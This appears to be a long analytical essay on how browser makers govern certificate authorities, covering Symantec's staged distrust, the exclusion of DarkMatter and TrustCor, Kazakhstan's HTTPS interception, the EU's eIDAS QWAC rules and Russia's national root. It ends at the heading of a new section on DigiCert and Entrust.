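Symantec bought VeriSign's certificate business in 2010 and also owned the Thawte, GeoTrust and RapidSSL brands. Between 2009 and 2015 its staff issued test certificates for domains the company did not control, including some of Google's. Symantec fired three employees when this came out and had to revise its "final report" several times. In response, Google required Symantec to put all new certificates in the public logs from June 2016.

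On 19 January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an outside researcher, reported another 108 improper certificates. According to *The start of the end for Symantec cert trust on Google's Chrome* (2017), the domain owners knew nothing about nine of them, and nobody had properly checked who controlled the domains in the other 99. Investigators traced the problem to CrossCert, a Korean company, and the confirmed total rose to 127.

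CrossCert was one of four partners, along with Certisign, Certisur and Certsuperior, that could issue certificates under Symantec's intermediates. Nothing in a certificate identified the partner that had issued it, so browser makers had no simple way to block CrossCert's certificates without also blocking those Symantec had issued itself. Symantec's system flagged suspicious requests, but CrossCert's employees could override the flags, and Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* notes that Symantec had no process for reviewing the overrides.

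By March, Google was describing at least 30,000 certificates as misissued. Symantec objected that it had identified only 127 and that they had harmed no consumers. Symantec had promised to recheck more than 10,000 certificates from CrossCert and, where it found poor validation, more than 20,000 from its other partners. Google's figure is thus roughly the number of certificates that rested on checks nobody could vouch for. It does not mean that 30,000 certificates had gone to the wrong people. But browsers have to rely on those checks, so Google's figure was a fair measure of the problem, even if "misissued" made it sound worse.

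### Audits of the partners

Symantec relied on audits to check whether its partners were following the rules. Certsuperior's audit found poorly trained staff, an insecure network and unauthorized people with access to certificate issuance. Before 2016, Certsuperior had used an unlicensed auditor. Certisur had no audit against the Baseline Requirements, the common rules for website certificates. Only Certisign's audits seemed to be in order, though its latest was overdue.

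CrossCert had clean audits from Ernst & Young's Korean office, but they covered only some of the intermediates it could use. The auditors first told Symantec that CrossCert had not disclosed the full list. They later said CrossCert had shortened the list "for budgetary reasons", as Symantec reported in Mozilla's bug tracker. Symantec then stopped accepting that office's audits.

Symantec argued that even a perfect audit would have missed the 127 certificates. CrossCert had issued all of them before June 2012 or after June 2016, and the clean audits covered July 2015 to June 2016. This is a reasonable defense of the auditors, but it does little to excuse Symantec, which had no other working check on its partners. Its own auditor, KPMG, had mainly checked whether the partners' reports had arrived and what opinions they contained. Symantec admitted that neither it nor KPMG had noticed that some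 required reports were missing.

Symantec had a similar problem with UniCredit, a company that ran its own intermediate under a Symantec root. UniCredit's certificates repeatedly broke the rules, and it never produced a satisfactory audit. Symantec eventually told it to stop issuing, but planned to leave the intermediate in place until the end of November 2016 so that UniCredit could move to another system. UniCredit issued another certificate in October, and Symantec revoked the intermediate only after that. The rules had required Symantec to revoke it as soon as UniCredit lost the right to issue.

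### From Google's first proposal to a sale

Google published its first proposal on 23 March 2017. Chrome would reject Symantec's longer-lived certificates in stages, and by early 2018 it would accept only those valid for nine months or less. It would also stop displaying the company names in Symantec's Extended Validation certificates for at least a year.

Google considered it too risky to remove Symantec immediately. In January 2015 Symantec had issued more than 30% of all valid certificates, and it accounted for 42% of the certificate checks in Firefox, though Google noted that busy websites inflated the 42% figure. Some older devices recognized only a few long-established roots, which made Symantec hard to replace. Google also feared that showing people too many warnings would teach them to ignore them.

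Website owners complained that they would suffer for Symantec's mistakes. One asked why Google could not simply make Symantec redo its checks under audit. Another commenter asked whether Symantec was getting gentler treatment than earlier CAs because it was "too big to fail". Symantec thought it would be disproportionate to revoke all of its partners' certificates.

Google and Symantec met on 12 May, and a week later Google published a compromise, which Markham (2017) shared with Mozilla's mailing list in *Google Plan for Symantec posted*. While Symantec built a new system, an independent CA that browsers already trusted would check customers and issue certificates on Symantec's behalf. New certificates could keep their normal lifetimes and Extended Validation display. Symantec welcomed the plan as less disruptive for its customers.

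Under the plan, browser makers would also hold both Symantec and the outside CA responsible if the CA misissued a certificate for a Symantec customer. Careless work could therefore get the CA's own roots removed from the browsers' lists. CrossCert had never faced that risk because it had no roots in those lists.

Kathleen Wilson, who ran Mozilla's root program, was not persuaded. She thought it would be safer for Symantec to do the checking itself, under closer audit, because its worst failures had involved third parties. But Symantec had also mishandled test certificates in-house and overlooked its partners' failures for years, so an established CA with its own business at stake was probably a better choice to do the checking.

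Symantec chose DigiCert, another large CA, for the role. It then decided to sell DigiCert its whole certificate business instead of building a new system. The browser makers kept to their plan after the sale because the old certificates still depended on the old checks.

### The staged distrust

Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out three dates. Chrome would not trust certificates that Symantec's old system issued after 1 December 2017. In April 2018 it would stop trusting those issued before June 2016, when compulsory logging began. In October 2018 it would stop trusting all remaining certificates from the old system.

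Google first wanted to start distrusting the oldest certificates in August 2017, but settled on April 2018 because many companies freeze changes to their systems over the winter holidays. Mozilla had proposed 1 December 2017, but *Final Decision by Google on Symantec* (Markham, 2017) pointed out that this would have made Firefox the first browser to take on the compatibility risk. When only one browser shows an error, people tend to blame the browser, so Mozilla stayed within a few weeks of Google's schedule.

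Many website owners waited until the last moment. According to Mozilla, about 1% of websites would have failed in the coming version of Firefox in early March 2018, but by its release in May the figure was below 0.15%. Weeks before the final step, well over 1% of the top million websites still used certificates that Firefox was about to reject, even though DigiCert was replacing them for free. Mozilla's *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust* explains that keeping to the schedule would have affected too many users. Mozilla moved the change from October to the next version of Firefox, released on 11 December.

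Chrome went ahead in October but phased in the change over several weeks. Mozilla's delay therefore probably did little harm, since any website that failed in Chrome had an urgent reason to replace its certificate whatever Firefox did. If both browsers had postponed, site owners who had ignored the deadline would have had little reason to take the next one seriously.

Some exceptions lasted longer. Companies could keep the old certificates working in Chrome on their own machines until 1 January 2019. Browser makers also exempted a few intermediates that other organizations ran under Symantec's roots, because nobody had questioned those organizations' operations. By April 2017, only Google and Apple remained in Symantec's program for such intermediates. The exemption had a sound basis, but it meant that Google was helping to judge a CA on which some of its own certificates depended. Mozilla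 removed ten of the old roots only in December 2020, according to its *CA/Additional Trust Changes*, and two more in 2021.

### Was Symantec too large to remove?

Browser makers did remove Symantec, so the strong form of the claim is false. But its size got it more time and better terms.

| | WoSign and StartCom | Symantec |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation begins | August 2016 | January 2017 |
| Cut-off for new certificates | 21 October 2016 | 1 December 2017 |
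| Full distrust in Chrome | September 2017 | October 2018 |
| Time from investigation to full distrust | About 13 months | About 21 months |

The two cases differed most in how quickly new certificates stopped being trusted. WoSign lost the ability to issue trusted certificates within about two months, while Symantec's old system kept it for more than ten months. Symantec's removal took three years, counting from the discovery of the test certificates in 2015.

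Symantec was removed more gradually than WoSign partly because of its size. Google gave Symantec's share of the web as a main reason for moving slowly, and that reason would not have applied to a small CA with the same record. The two CAs' misconduct also differed. WoSign had lied to Mozilla, and a CA that lies cannot be trusted to run its own transition. Google accused Symantec of slow and incomplete disclosure, but the central charge was poor supervision.

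Several things made the delay tolerable. Mozilla's list of Symantec's failures includes no theft of a signing key, whereas DigiNotar's intruder could forge certificates at will. Logging let outsiders spot bad certificates issued after June 2016, and the plan removed most of the older certificates first. From December 2017 DigiCert handled new certificates, so the number at risk kept shrinking. Google also reserved the right to move faster if new risks emerged. If someone had stolen one of Symantec's root keys, none of this would have helped much, and browser makers would have had to choose between breaking a large part of the web and leaving its users exposed.

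### What audits are good for

Both cases support the complaint that a CA pays for its own audit and supplies the small sample of evidence that auditors test. CrossCert decided which intermediates its auditors would examine, and it saved money by leaving some out. Hurst adds on Unmitigated Risk that an annual audit covers a past period. A CA's systems may change thousands of times between audits, so the system an auditor described is rarely the one in use when a browser checks a certificate.

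A CA can also influence how its audit results look. Symantec split its 2016 audit year into two periods. The reports on the first period listed many of the same problems as the previous year's, and those on the second were mostly clean. Mozilla suspected that Symantec had split the year to avoid a full year of bad reports.

Yet auditors did find serious problems. In Symantec's reports for 2015, they stated that unauthorized employees could issue certificates, that nobody had reviewed some system logs, and that audits were missing or invalid for three of five outside companies with their own intermediates. Mozilla's root program received these reports but failed to object. Mozilla later conceded that it could not reasonably punish Symantec just for having had them.

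The reports were still useful in 2017 because they showed that Symantec had known about some of the weaknesses for years. Fear of a bad report also affects how CAs behave, but not always for the better. Mozilla believed that StartCom had backdated Tyro's certificate partly to keep the violation out of its audit.

Hurst wants CAs to supplement audits with evidence from their running systems, but would keep the auditors. Someone still has to judge whether a CA's policy is sensible and whether its staff follow procedure when something goes wrong. The compromise with Symantec was meant to make audits more useful for this. In the first year, the outside CA had to publish audit reports covering consecutive periods of at most 90 days. Google could also ask Symantec for a report on its new system that described each test the auditor ran and the result, which would give a root program much more to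 question than a one-page opinion.

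## DarkMatter and TrustCor: exclusion without proof of a forged certificate

Browser makers acted against DigiNotar, WoSign and Symantec because of how those certificate authorities (CAs) had issued or protected certificates. In 2019 Mozilla refused to trust a CA called DarkMatter, and in 2022 browser makers dropped another, TrustCor, although nobody had shown that either had issued a certificate to an impostor. These decisions depended on reports of surveillance work outside the certificate business, by DarkMatter and by companies with ties to TrustCor.

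### DarkMatter's application to Mozilla

DarkMatter, a cybersecurity company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), asked Mozilla in December 2017 to add its roots to Firefox, according to SecurityWeek. It already held intermediate certificates from QuoVadis, a CA that DigiCert later bought, and controlled the keys for those certificates, so browsers accepted certificates that DarkMatter issued for any website.

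In early 2019, Reuters reported that DarkMatter had taken part in hacking campaigns whose targets included journalists, human rights activists and political rivals. Thayer (2019), who managed Mozilla's CA program, asked Mozilla's public mailing list in *DarkMatter Concerns* whether Mozilla should refuse DarkMatter's root certificates and also block its intermediate certificates. Thayer knew of no direct evidence that DarkMatter had misused a certificate, but thought the reports made misuse likely.

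DarkMatter replied that all its work was defensive. Its chief executive sent Mozilla a letter calling the coverage misleading. Jonathan Rudenberg, a participant in the discussion, pointed out that the letter did not directly deny any of the reports and that "defensive" could mean many things.

Participants in the discussion found that DarkMatter had broken rules, but none of the violations pointed to spying. The CA/Browser Forum's rules require at least 64 random bits in each certificate's serial number, which makes some attacks on the CA's signature harder. Another participant, Corey Bonnell, checked 235 DarkMatter certificates and found that the first bit was always zero, which left 63 random bits. DarkMatter first argued that its numbers complied, then agreed to replace the certificates. Other CAs had kept their roots after similar mistakes.

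DigiCert could have revoked the intermediates itself. It said it did not revoke certificates on allegations alone, but would revoke them if a root program formally asked. This is a sensible policy for a CA, since governments and angry crowds also make allegations, but it left the decision to the browser makers.

### Mozilla's refusal

Mozilla's policy had always allowed it to exclude a CA at its discretion, but in practice Mozilla had admitted CAs that passed their audits and met the written requirements. Matthew Hardeman, who followed the program as an outsider, could not recall Mozilla turning anyone down on subjective grounds, and feared the program would lose its transparency if it did. Ryan Sleevi of Google, writing in a personal capacity, answered that the requirements were never as objective as they looked, because they depended on auditors' opinions.

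One precedent was CNNIC, a Chinese CA that Mozilla had admitted despite warnings about its links to surveillance, because nobody could show that it had broken a rule. In 2015 an intermediate CA under CNNIC's root issued false certificates that were used to intercept traffic. But Mozilla had also admitted TeliaSonera, a Nordic telecom company, over similar objections, and by 2019 nobody had shown that it had knowingly issued a fraudulent certificate. The two cases show that such warnings deserve attention, but they don't establish how often the warnings prove right.

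In July 2019 Kathleen Wilson declined DarkMatter's request and blocked its intermediates in Firefox. She compared Mozilla to the guarantor of a large loan, who has almost no recourse if the borrower defaults and so should be very sure of the borrower beforehand. She left DarkMatter the option of selling certificates under an established CA that kept the private keys and checked who controlled each domain.

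My TechDecisions reported that DarkMatter's general counsel, Benjamin Gabriel, saw "a hidden organizational animus" in the decision and called it incompatible with due process. The company also objected to Mozilla's reliance on news articles.

### TrustCor and the data-collecting kit

TrustCor was a small CA registered in Panama, and browsers already trusted its roots. In November 2022, Joel Reardon, a computer scientist at the University of Calgary, told Mozilla's mailing list about TrustCor's links to a company called Measurement Systems (Reardon 2022, *concerns about Trustcor*). He and Serge Egelman of the University of California, Berkeley, had earlier exposed a software kit that Measurement Systems paid developers to include in their apps. The kit collected users' phone numbers, email addresses and exact locations, according to press coverage copied into *CA's TLS Certificate Bundle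 in base = BAD*, a post on a mailing list for the FreeBSD operating system. Google had banned the kit from its app store.

Reardon had traced the kit's web domains to Vostrom Holdings, which does business as Packet Forensics and sells interception equipment to authorities. TrustCor and Measurement Systems had registered in Panama a month apart, with identical lists of corporate officers. Egelman added that a test version of MsgSafe, TrustCor's email app, contained the kit. That copy was readable, while every other copy the researchers had found was scrambled to hide how it worked.

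Reardon said he had found no bad certificate from TrustCor. He could check only the public logs of website certificates, because he knew of no comparable record for certificates that protect email or sign software.

### Questions, answers and three different cut-offs

Mozilla (2022) replied about two hours after Reardon's post. It gave TrustCor two weeks to explain its ownership, its auditor's qualifications and the kit's presence in its app. It listed four possible outcomes, from full reinstatement to rapid removal. If the matter was still open at the deadline, Firefox would reject new TrustCor certificates while the inquiry continued.

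Google also noted that TrustCor's auditor had no other publicly trusted CA as a client. Apple asked where TrustCor's Ontario headquarters was, since the listed address appeared to be a row of shops. Google had examined TrustCor's website certificates and found no sign of misissuance.

TrustCor blamed a contract developer for adding the kit without permission. It said the test app had few users, most of them employees, and that the certificate business ran separately from MsgSafe. When Reardon asked whether the developer could have compromised TrustCor in other ways, it said the developer had never had access to the CA's systems. TrustCor acknowledged that it had once shared a group of investors with Measurement Systems, but said those investors had no control over the CA and that staff had owned the company since 2021. It argued that most CAs would come under suspicion if shared investors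 were enough to condemn one.

That argument has some force. Until shortly before the DarkMatter debate, the main owner of Sectigo, a large CA, also owned NSO Group, a notorious spyware company, and Sectigo's roots stayed trusted. But TrustCor's ties went beyond a shared investor. Mozilla listed facts that TrustCor had not disputed, including the kit in TrustCor's own app and a chief financial officer who was also an officer of the companies that owned both TrustCor and Measurement Systems. One executive ran both the CA and MsgSafe day to day, which made their separation less convincing.

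TrustCor's manner also hurt it. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, thought most of the original concerns did not justify distrust, but he lost confidence because he found the replies combative and evasive. He also tested MsgSafe, whose website said the company could not read customers' email. After resetting a password he could still open old messages, so the company must have been able to read them. Dimitris Zacharopoulos of HARICA, the Greek CA, remembered TrustCor's staff as constructive colleagues and pointed to its good record on past incidents. A company should not lose its business for being rude under pressure, but a false claim about encryption is more serious because a CA's job is to make statements that others rely on without checking.

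On 30 November Mozilla concluded that the risk of keeping TrustCor outweighed the benefit. Firefox would reject TrustCor certificates dated after that day and accept older ones until they expired.

Microsoft chose 1 November, a week before Reardon's post. TrustCor said it received no warning and that the earlier date affected more than 1,200 customers who had obtained certificates in November. If so, Microsoft penalized customers who could not have known about the accusations when they ordered.

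Google announced on 15 December that Chrome would stop accepting any TrustCor certificates, old or new, from about 7 March 2023. This was harsher than Mozilla's plan, and Google had found nothing wrong with the existing certificates, but website owners had nearly three months to replace them.

### Is reasonable doubt enough?

The argument for excluding a CA once browser makers have reasonable doubts about it is that a CA can impersonate any website, and people may discover the misuse too late to prevent harm.

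A CA can impersonate any website if it controls its own keys and nothing limits which names it can certify. Reardon told the University of Calgary (2022) that "we trust these entities completely for internet security". An attacker with a false certificate must still get between the user and the real website, but a government that controls the local network can do that.

A CA's power to impersonate websites can be limited. DarkMatter's first intermediate certificates, from 2016, were meant to work only for names ending in .ae, the UAE's domain. DarkMatter replaced them with unrestricted ones because many local organizations used .com or .org addresses. Mozilla's offer to let DarkMatter work under another CA's control would also have removed most of the danger. A browser maker that doubts a CA's intentions can therefore sometimes take away this power without driving the CA out of business.

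The claim that people may find misuse too late was stronger in 2019 than it is now. DarkMatter promised to log its certificates publicly, but Sleevi pointed out that Firefox did not yet require proof of logging, so it would have accepted an unlogged forgery. Where browsers require that proof, a CA that forges a certificate leaves signed evidence that could end its business. This should deter a CA that wants to stay in business, but may not deter one whose owners would give up the business for a single valuable interception. Even Cloudflare missed Fina's unauthorized certificates in the logs, and a small human rights group is less likely to be watching them.

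Even if both claims are true, they apply to every CA, so the conclusion also requires a reason to think this CA is more likely than others to abuse its position. Reuters provided one for DarkMatter by reporting that the company itself broke into the devices of people its certificates could help it deceive. The reason was weaker for TrustCor, which had links to a surveillance business but was not shown to have carried out surveillance for it. TrustCor's misleading claims about MsgSafe and its incomplete answers added to the doubt.

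The harm a mistake could do also matters. Thayer argued that there were already plenty of CAs, so Mozilla had little reason to accept one it lacked confidence in. TrustCor mostly served customers of a single provider of internet addresses. Wrongly excluding a small CA hurts its owners' business and forces its customers to switch, but wrongly keeping it may expose people's private messages or, under some governments, lead to their imprisonment. Reasonable doubt was therefore enough to exclude both DarkMatter and TrustCor. The same doubt about a CA as large as Symantec would call for limits on new certificates first.

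### Objections to how browser makers decide

Mozilla had no written test for suspicious ties when it judged either company. It was discussing a draft by March 2023. Its current guidance is to exclude a CA if there is "reasonable suspicion" that the CA's owners or managers link it closely to a spyware distributor, or to a business involved in certain kinds of surveillance or espionage. The written test gives CAs fair warning, although it remains vague about how close the link must be. Mozilla still reserves the right not to explain its decisions about which CAs to include.

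The objection to relying on journalism is weaker. Spyware companies rarely publish their client lists, so a rule that ignored news reports would miss much of the available evidence. Reports can still be wrong, and Sleevi cited a disputed Bloomberg story about spy chips in servers as a reason for caution. The TrustCor evidence was easier to verify because anyone could look up the company records and inspect the app.

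The DarkMatter debate also raised the possibility of national bias. Alex Gaynor argued that American intelligence agencies answer to courts and elected leaders, while the UAE's do not. Nick Lamb replied by citing the US Senate's report on torture and said users needed protection from both governments. Mozilla's current criteria use published scores for internet freedom and corruption, which at least apply the same test to every country. The TrustCor case suggests that browser makers are suspicious of the US government too, since Packet Forensics was an American company with a Pentagon contract.

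Google has a conflict of interest because, as Hardman notes, it issues certificates through its own CA while deciding which other CAs Chrome trusts. It had little to gain commercially from removing TrustCor, but the conflict would be serious if it removed a large rival. Publishing its evidence for a removal would help outsiders judge its motives.

Defenders of the system reply that browser makers give reasons in public, that several root programs decide independently, and that no company has a right to be trusted. Mozilla's reasoning was unusually open. The independence of the programs offers less protection than it seems to, because a CA that loses one major browser can hardly sell certificates even if every other browser keeps it. In TrustCor's case, the programs also all started from the same researchers' findings. And although no company has a right to be trusted, one that has built a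 business under published rules can reasonably expect browser makers to follow them.

### What a fair procedure would need

A root program should tell the CA what it suspects and on what evidence, unless there are signs of an attack in progress. Mozilla did this well with TrustCor. The program should judge the CA by a standard published beforehand and explain which facts met that standard. It should also give the CA time to answer, as Mozilla did in both cases.

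Users need protection while questions about a CA remain open. Mozilla's plan to reject new certificates during that time would have limited the danger without breaking existing websites. As with WoSign, the cut-off relied on the dates in the certificates, and Mozilla threatened to remove the CA sooner if it backdated any. Log timestamps would be safer for website certificates. If a root program suspects that a CA has already issued forgeries, it has to block the old certificates too.

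A program should also make it hard for an excluded company to return unnoticed. In the Tor Project's *Distrust DarkMatter Intermediate CAs*, a developer of the privacy-focused Tor Browser thought blocking one intermediate was probably pointless because a company could easily get another under a different name, although EFF, an American digital rights group, had urged browser makers to revoke the DarkMatter intermediate. Mozilla addressed this risk in 2022 by forbidding other CAs from cross-signing TrustCor's roots and requiring any CA that took TrustCor on to do the checking and issuing itself.

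Neither company could appeal to anyone outside the root programs. People who took no part in the original decision could check whether the facts were right and whether the program had followed its own standard, then publish their findings. Such a review could be useful without the power to force a browser to trust a CA. If the block stayed in place during the review, a CA could not use an appeal to stay trusted long enough to carry out an attack.

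## Kazakhstan and the European Union: governments contest the browsers' power

Browser makers decide which certificate authorities (CAs) their users trust, and governments have no vote. Kazakhstan, Russia and the European Union have each challenged this. In 2019 Kazakhstan told its citizens to install a government root certificate and used it to intercept their encrypted traffic. Russia set up a national root in 2022, after Western CAs stopped serving many of its organizations. In 2024 the EU passed a law requiring browsers to recognize website certificates from providers that its member states supervise.

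### How Kazakhstan intercepted encrypted traffic

Kazakhstan first tried the usual process, asking Mozilla in 2015 to include its root certificate in Firefox. It also changed its communications law to require internet providers to apply a "national security certificate" to foreign traffic. Mozilla refused the request because the audit reports were incomplete and the root might be used to intercept traffic. Several organizations sued over the law, and the government dropped the plan.

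On 17 July 2019 Kazakhstan's government tried to get a root certificate trusted without browser makers' consent. Internet providers told customers to install the root, called Qaznet Trust Network, on every phone and computer, or they would have trouble reaching some websites. Browsers let people add their own roots because many companies inspect traffic on machines they manage.

When someone who had installed the root opened facebook.com, equipment at Kazakhtelecom, the state-owned operator, intercepted the connection and answered in Facebook's place. It fetched Facebook's real certificate, made a copy with a different public key, and signed the copy with a key that traced back to the Qaznet root. The browser accepted the copy and showed the usual lock icon. The equipment then opened its own connection to Facebook and relayed the traffic, so the operator could read messages and passwords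 and, as EFF pointed out, alter them. Certificate Transparency did not prevent this, because Chrome requires proof of logging only from public CAs.

People who did not install the root could not open most of the targeted sites. Those sites used a setting that makes browsers reject any faulty certificate, without a warning that users can click past.

Sundara Raman, Evdokimov and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Large Scale HTTPS Interception in Kazakhstan*, measured the system while it was running. The system reacted to connections in either direction, so they could test most of it from North America. They connected to 6,736 servers in Kazakhstan, named a site such as facebook.com in the unencrypted part of each request, and checked whether a forged certificate came back. They received one for 7% of the servers when testing from North America and for 24% when testing from a rented machine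 inside the country. All the affected paths ran through Kazakhtelecom.

They then tested the 10,000 most popular domains, and only 37 triggered the interception. Google owned 20 of these, Facebook seven, and the Russian internet company Mail.Ru another seven. The researchers concluded that the aim was surveillance, which is convincing. Internet providers had described the certificate as protection against fraud, hacking and illegal content, but a security filter would hardly concentrate on email and social networks. The researchers could not tell how many people the interception affected, because none of the companies they contacted could share data.

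The system also exposed people to other attackers. For the first few days, its forged certificates used short keys that other governments could probably break. CPJ, a press freedom group, relayed a report that some users had to download the root certificate over an insecure connection, where a hacker could have replaced it.

### Browsers block a root that users had installed

The government turned the system off on 7 August, after 21 days of intermittent use, and said it would use it again "when there is a threat". Two weeks later Firefox and Chrome blocked the Qaznet root, even on devices whose owners had installed it. Microsec, a Hungarian CA, reported that Safari did the same.

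Browser makers overrode their own users, which they normally avoid. They had good reason, because internet providers had misled people about the certificate, and people who refused it lost access to major websites.

The block covered only one root, so the government could get around it by making another. It did so in December 2020, when it told residents of the capital to install a new root for what it called a cybersecurity exercise. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla blocked that one too. *Kazakhstan*, by OONI, a group that measures internet censorship, later found 19 internet providers intercepting traffic with the same certificate. Browser makers could stop each root from working in their software, but the government still ran the network and could make websites unreachable.

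### The European Union's qualified certificates

The EU created qualified website authentication certificates (QWACs) in its 2014 regulation on electronic identification, eIDAS. A QWAC names the company or person behind a website, and only a provider supervised by an EU country can issue one. Browsers mostly ignored this extra information. Software engineer Bozho notes in *eIDAS 2.0, QWACs And The Security Of The Web* that Mozilla saw QWACs as a return to Extended Validation certificates, which browsers had already stopped displaying prominently.

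Browser makers had already accepted some of these providers. Mozilla (2022) counted 22 QWAC providers in its root store and seven more applying. Mozilla had removed two over persistent problems and refused one, and two others had left voluntarily. The accepted providers had met the same conditions as any other CA, and the dispute was over who should set those conditions.

The revised eIDAS regulation took effect in May 2024. Under Article 45, qualified website authentication certificates (QWACs) "shall be recognised by providers of web-browsers", which must also display the owner's identity "in a user-friendly manner". Small browser makers have five years before they must support the certificates. Another clause bars "any mandatory requirements other than" those in the regulation. This alarmed browser makers because their root programs work by setting mandatory requirements.

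### The objections

*How does Article 45 enable the interception of web traffic?*, published by Last Chance for eIDAS, a campaign against the draft, pointed out that every member state could designate providers. Since any trusted CA can certify any website, a provider approved in one country could impersonate websites in all the others, and browsers might have no legal way to stop trusting it.

The Record reported that industry groups including the Linux Foundation, Cloudflare and Mozilla called the proposal a "dangerous intervention". OpenSSF's *Industry Joint Statement on Article 45 in the EU eIDAS Regulation* (2023) warned that the proposal could introduce root certificates that fell short of established security standards.

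In TechRadar's *The EU's quest to fix the internet*, Mozilla's Udbhav Tiwari said that browsers must be able to act very quickly because attacks happen within hours and can last less than a day. Tiwari's campaign asked for a cybersecurity exemption for root stores.

Mozilla also feared that the EU's plan would set a precedent. It compared the plan to a proposal by Mauritius's communications regulator to decrypt social media traffic, and called the two technically the same. Mozilla acknowledged that the comparison was unfair to the EU's intentions, but a government that wanted to intercept traffic could cite a European law that forced browsers to accept state-approved roots.

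### The case for public oversight

The Commission's side argued that QWACs make the web more transparent by showing who runs a website, but cannot work without browsers' support. It said the law had to require browsers to recognize QWACs because they had not done so voluntarily since 2014. *Response to eIDAS briefing note* (2023), which quotes this argument, replied that providers had always been free to follow the browsers' process.

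That reply does not answer the democratic objection to the browsers' process. American organizations run all four main root programs. They can end a European company's certificate business at their own discretion, and Google has this power while running its own CA. A public supervisor acts under a law passed by an elected parliament, and a company can challenge the supervisor's decisions in court.

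The providers had commercial interests too. ESD (2023), which speaks for European providers, supported the draft and noted that Mozilla, with 3% of the market, was the only browser maker to sign the industry statement. That has little bearing on whether the statement was right, and Apple, Google, Microsoft, Opera and Vivaldi had also joined Mozilla in objecting to an earlier technical plan, according to CCADB's *Qualified Website Authentication Certificates Interoperability* (2020). Websites do not have to use QWACs, but after the law passed, Knop reported in *Dubious advertising for useless eIDAS certificates* that some providers were using uncertainty about the law to sell needlessly expensive certificates.

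### What changed in the final text

The Internet Society (2023) complained that the draft was ambiguous. According to *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* (Dikshit et al., 2025), supporters dismissed some of the critics' arguments as disinformation. The ambiguity seems to have been real, because lawmakers narrowed the explanation of what "recognition" means in the final text. Under an earlier draft, quoted in Helme's *What the QWAC*, browsers should not deny the authenticity of QWACs. The adopted version (European Union, 2024) limits this to the "sole purpose" of confirming who owns a website and leaves browser makers free to handle "web security, domain authentication and the encryption of web traffic" as they think best.

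These assurances are in the preamble, which guides how courts read a law but cannot override its articles. The ban on other mandatory requirements is in Article 45 itself. inza.blog's *Final text of article 45 in #EIDAS2 Regulation* (2023) reproduced the text negotiators had agreed by November 2023, which already contained the ban.

Article 45a contains a limited version of the exemption that campaigners wanted. A browser maker may take precautionary measures if it has "substantiated concerns related to security breaches or the loss of integrity" of particular certificates. It can act first, but must then promptly write to the Commission, the national supervisor, the provider and the certificate's owner, explaining its concerns and what it has done. The supervisor then investigates, but Article 45a sets no deadline for the investigation. If the certificate keeps its qualified status, the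 supervisor must ask the browser maker to end the measures.

This answers Tiwari's point about speed, since a browser does not need permission to block a certificate. But the grounds for blocking are narrow. They would have covered DigiNotar's forged certificates, but probably not the case against TrustCor, where nobody had found a bad certificate. They are also poorly suited to a CA with weak supervision whose certificates have not yet caused known harm, as was largely true of Symantec.

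### Two certificates for one website

The technical rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025) removed much of the danger by allowing a website to use a QWAC alongside its ordinary certificate rather than in place of it. The regulation came almost seven months after the law's deadline, and it applies from 6 January 2027 to give auditors time to check the providers.

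In the code that Chromium (2025) published for Chrome, the browser first makes an encrypted connection using its own rules, and stops if the ordinary certificate fails. It then looks in the website's response for a link to a QWAC, which must be on the same site. Chrome downloads the QWAC and checks that it matches both the website's name and the ordinary certificate. A dishonest provider could still attach a false company name to a website, but its separate QWAC could not make Chrome accept an encrypted connection it would otherwise refuse.

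Google has also kept its power to drop European CAs. The Stack's *Chrome to warn over certs from Taiwanese, Hungarian CAs* (2025) reported that Chrome would reject new certificates from Netlock, a Hungarian CA, from about August 2025. Google cited a pattern of rule violations and broken promises to improve. It removed Netlock from the list that governs ordinary connections on those grounds, which would probably not have been enough under Article 45a.

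QWAC providers got part of what they wanted. Bitkom, a German industry association, asked in *eIDAS Implementing Act* (2025) that providers not have to join browsers' root programs. They don't have to if the QWAC is a separate certificate, but the website still needs an ordinary certificate from a CA that browsers trust. Bitkom also wanted the rules to cover QWACs that payment companies use outside browsers, and the Commission included standards for those.

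Keeler, a Mozilla engineer, added a list of QWAC issuers to Firefox 146 in *include qwac trust anchors*, then switched the feature off in *disable QWACs for now*. Firefox 153 turned it back on by default on desktop computers but not on Android, according to Keeler's *enable QWACs by default on desktop*. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) presents this as preparation for the EU's requirements. Chromium's *VerifyQWACs* shows that in 2025 Google was building a display for QWACs into Chrome's page information panel. The display was then behind an experimental setting.

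### Russia builds its own root

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, sanctions and the withdrawal of Western CAs left many Russian organizations unable to renew their certificates. In March the digital ministry began offering them free certificates under a new national root. Yandex Browser, a popular Russian browser, accepted the root, but Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not. Sberbank, the country's largest bank, announced in September that it was moving its websites to the national certificates.

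A Sberbank customer who used Chrome then had to switch to a Russian browser, install the root or put up with warnings. The government had a real problem, because its banks could no longer buy certificates abroad. But anyone who installed the root gave the Russian state the same technical means of interception that Kazakhstan had used. Yandex reduced this risk by accepting the national certificates only for websites on a published list. Chrome and Firefox apply no such limit to a root that a user adds by hand.

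### Should governments or browser makers control root stores?

| | Who could be held to account | Who could be overruled | What happened to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Hardly anyone, although lawsuits preceded the retreat in 2015 | The government and users, by browser makers | Interception or lost access, then protection from the blocked roots |
| European Union | Supervisors and lawmakers, through courts and elections | Browser makers, on recognizing and displaying identity | More information about website owners, with ordinary connection checks intact |
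| Russia | Neither the state nor foreign CAs, in practice | Neither side, since each kept its own list | Warnings, a change of browser or a risky root |

Elections are a weaker safeguard for web certificates than for most public services, which limits the democratic appeal of public control. A supervisor in Hungary could approve a root that affects websites in both Hungary and Germany, but German voters cannot remove that supervisor. Governments are also among the attackers that encryption is meant to keep out, and they may be reluctant to cut off a provider that their own agencies depend on. Even a government acting in good faith can be under strong pressure to keep such a provider, as the Dutch government was when it requested a delay after DigiNotar.

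Browser makers are better placed than governments to withdraw trust quickly, and in Kazakhstan they protected people when the government would not. But a company that they exclude unfairly has little recourse. The duty in Article 45a to notify everyone affected would improve any root program. The supervisor's power to ask for a block to end is riskier, because restoring an unsafe root can do more harm than blocking a safe one.

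## DigiCert and Entrust in 2024: when customers and a court resisted revocation

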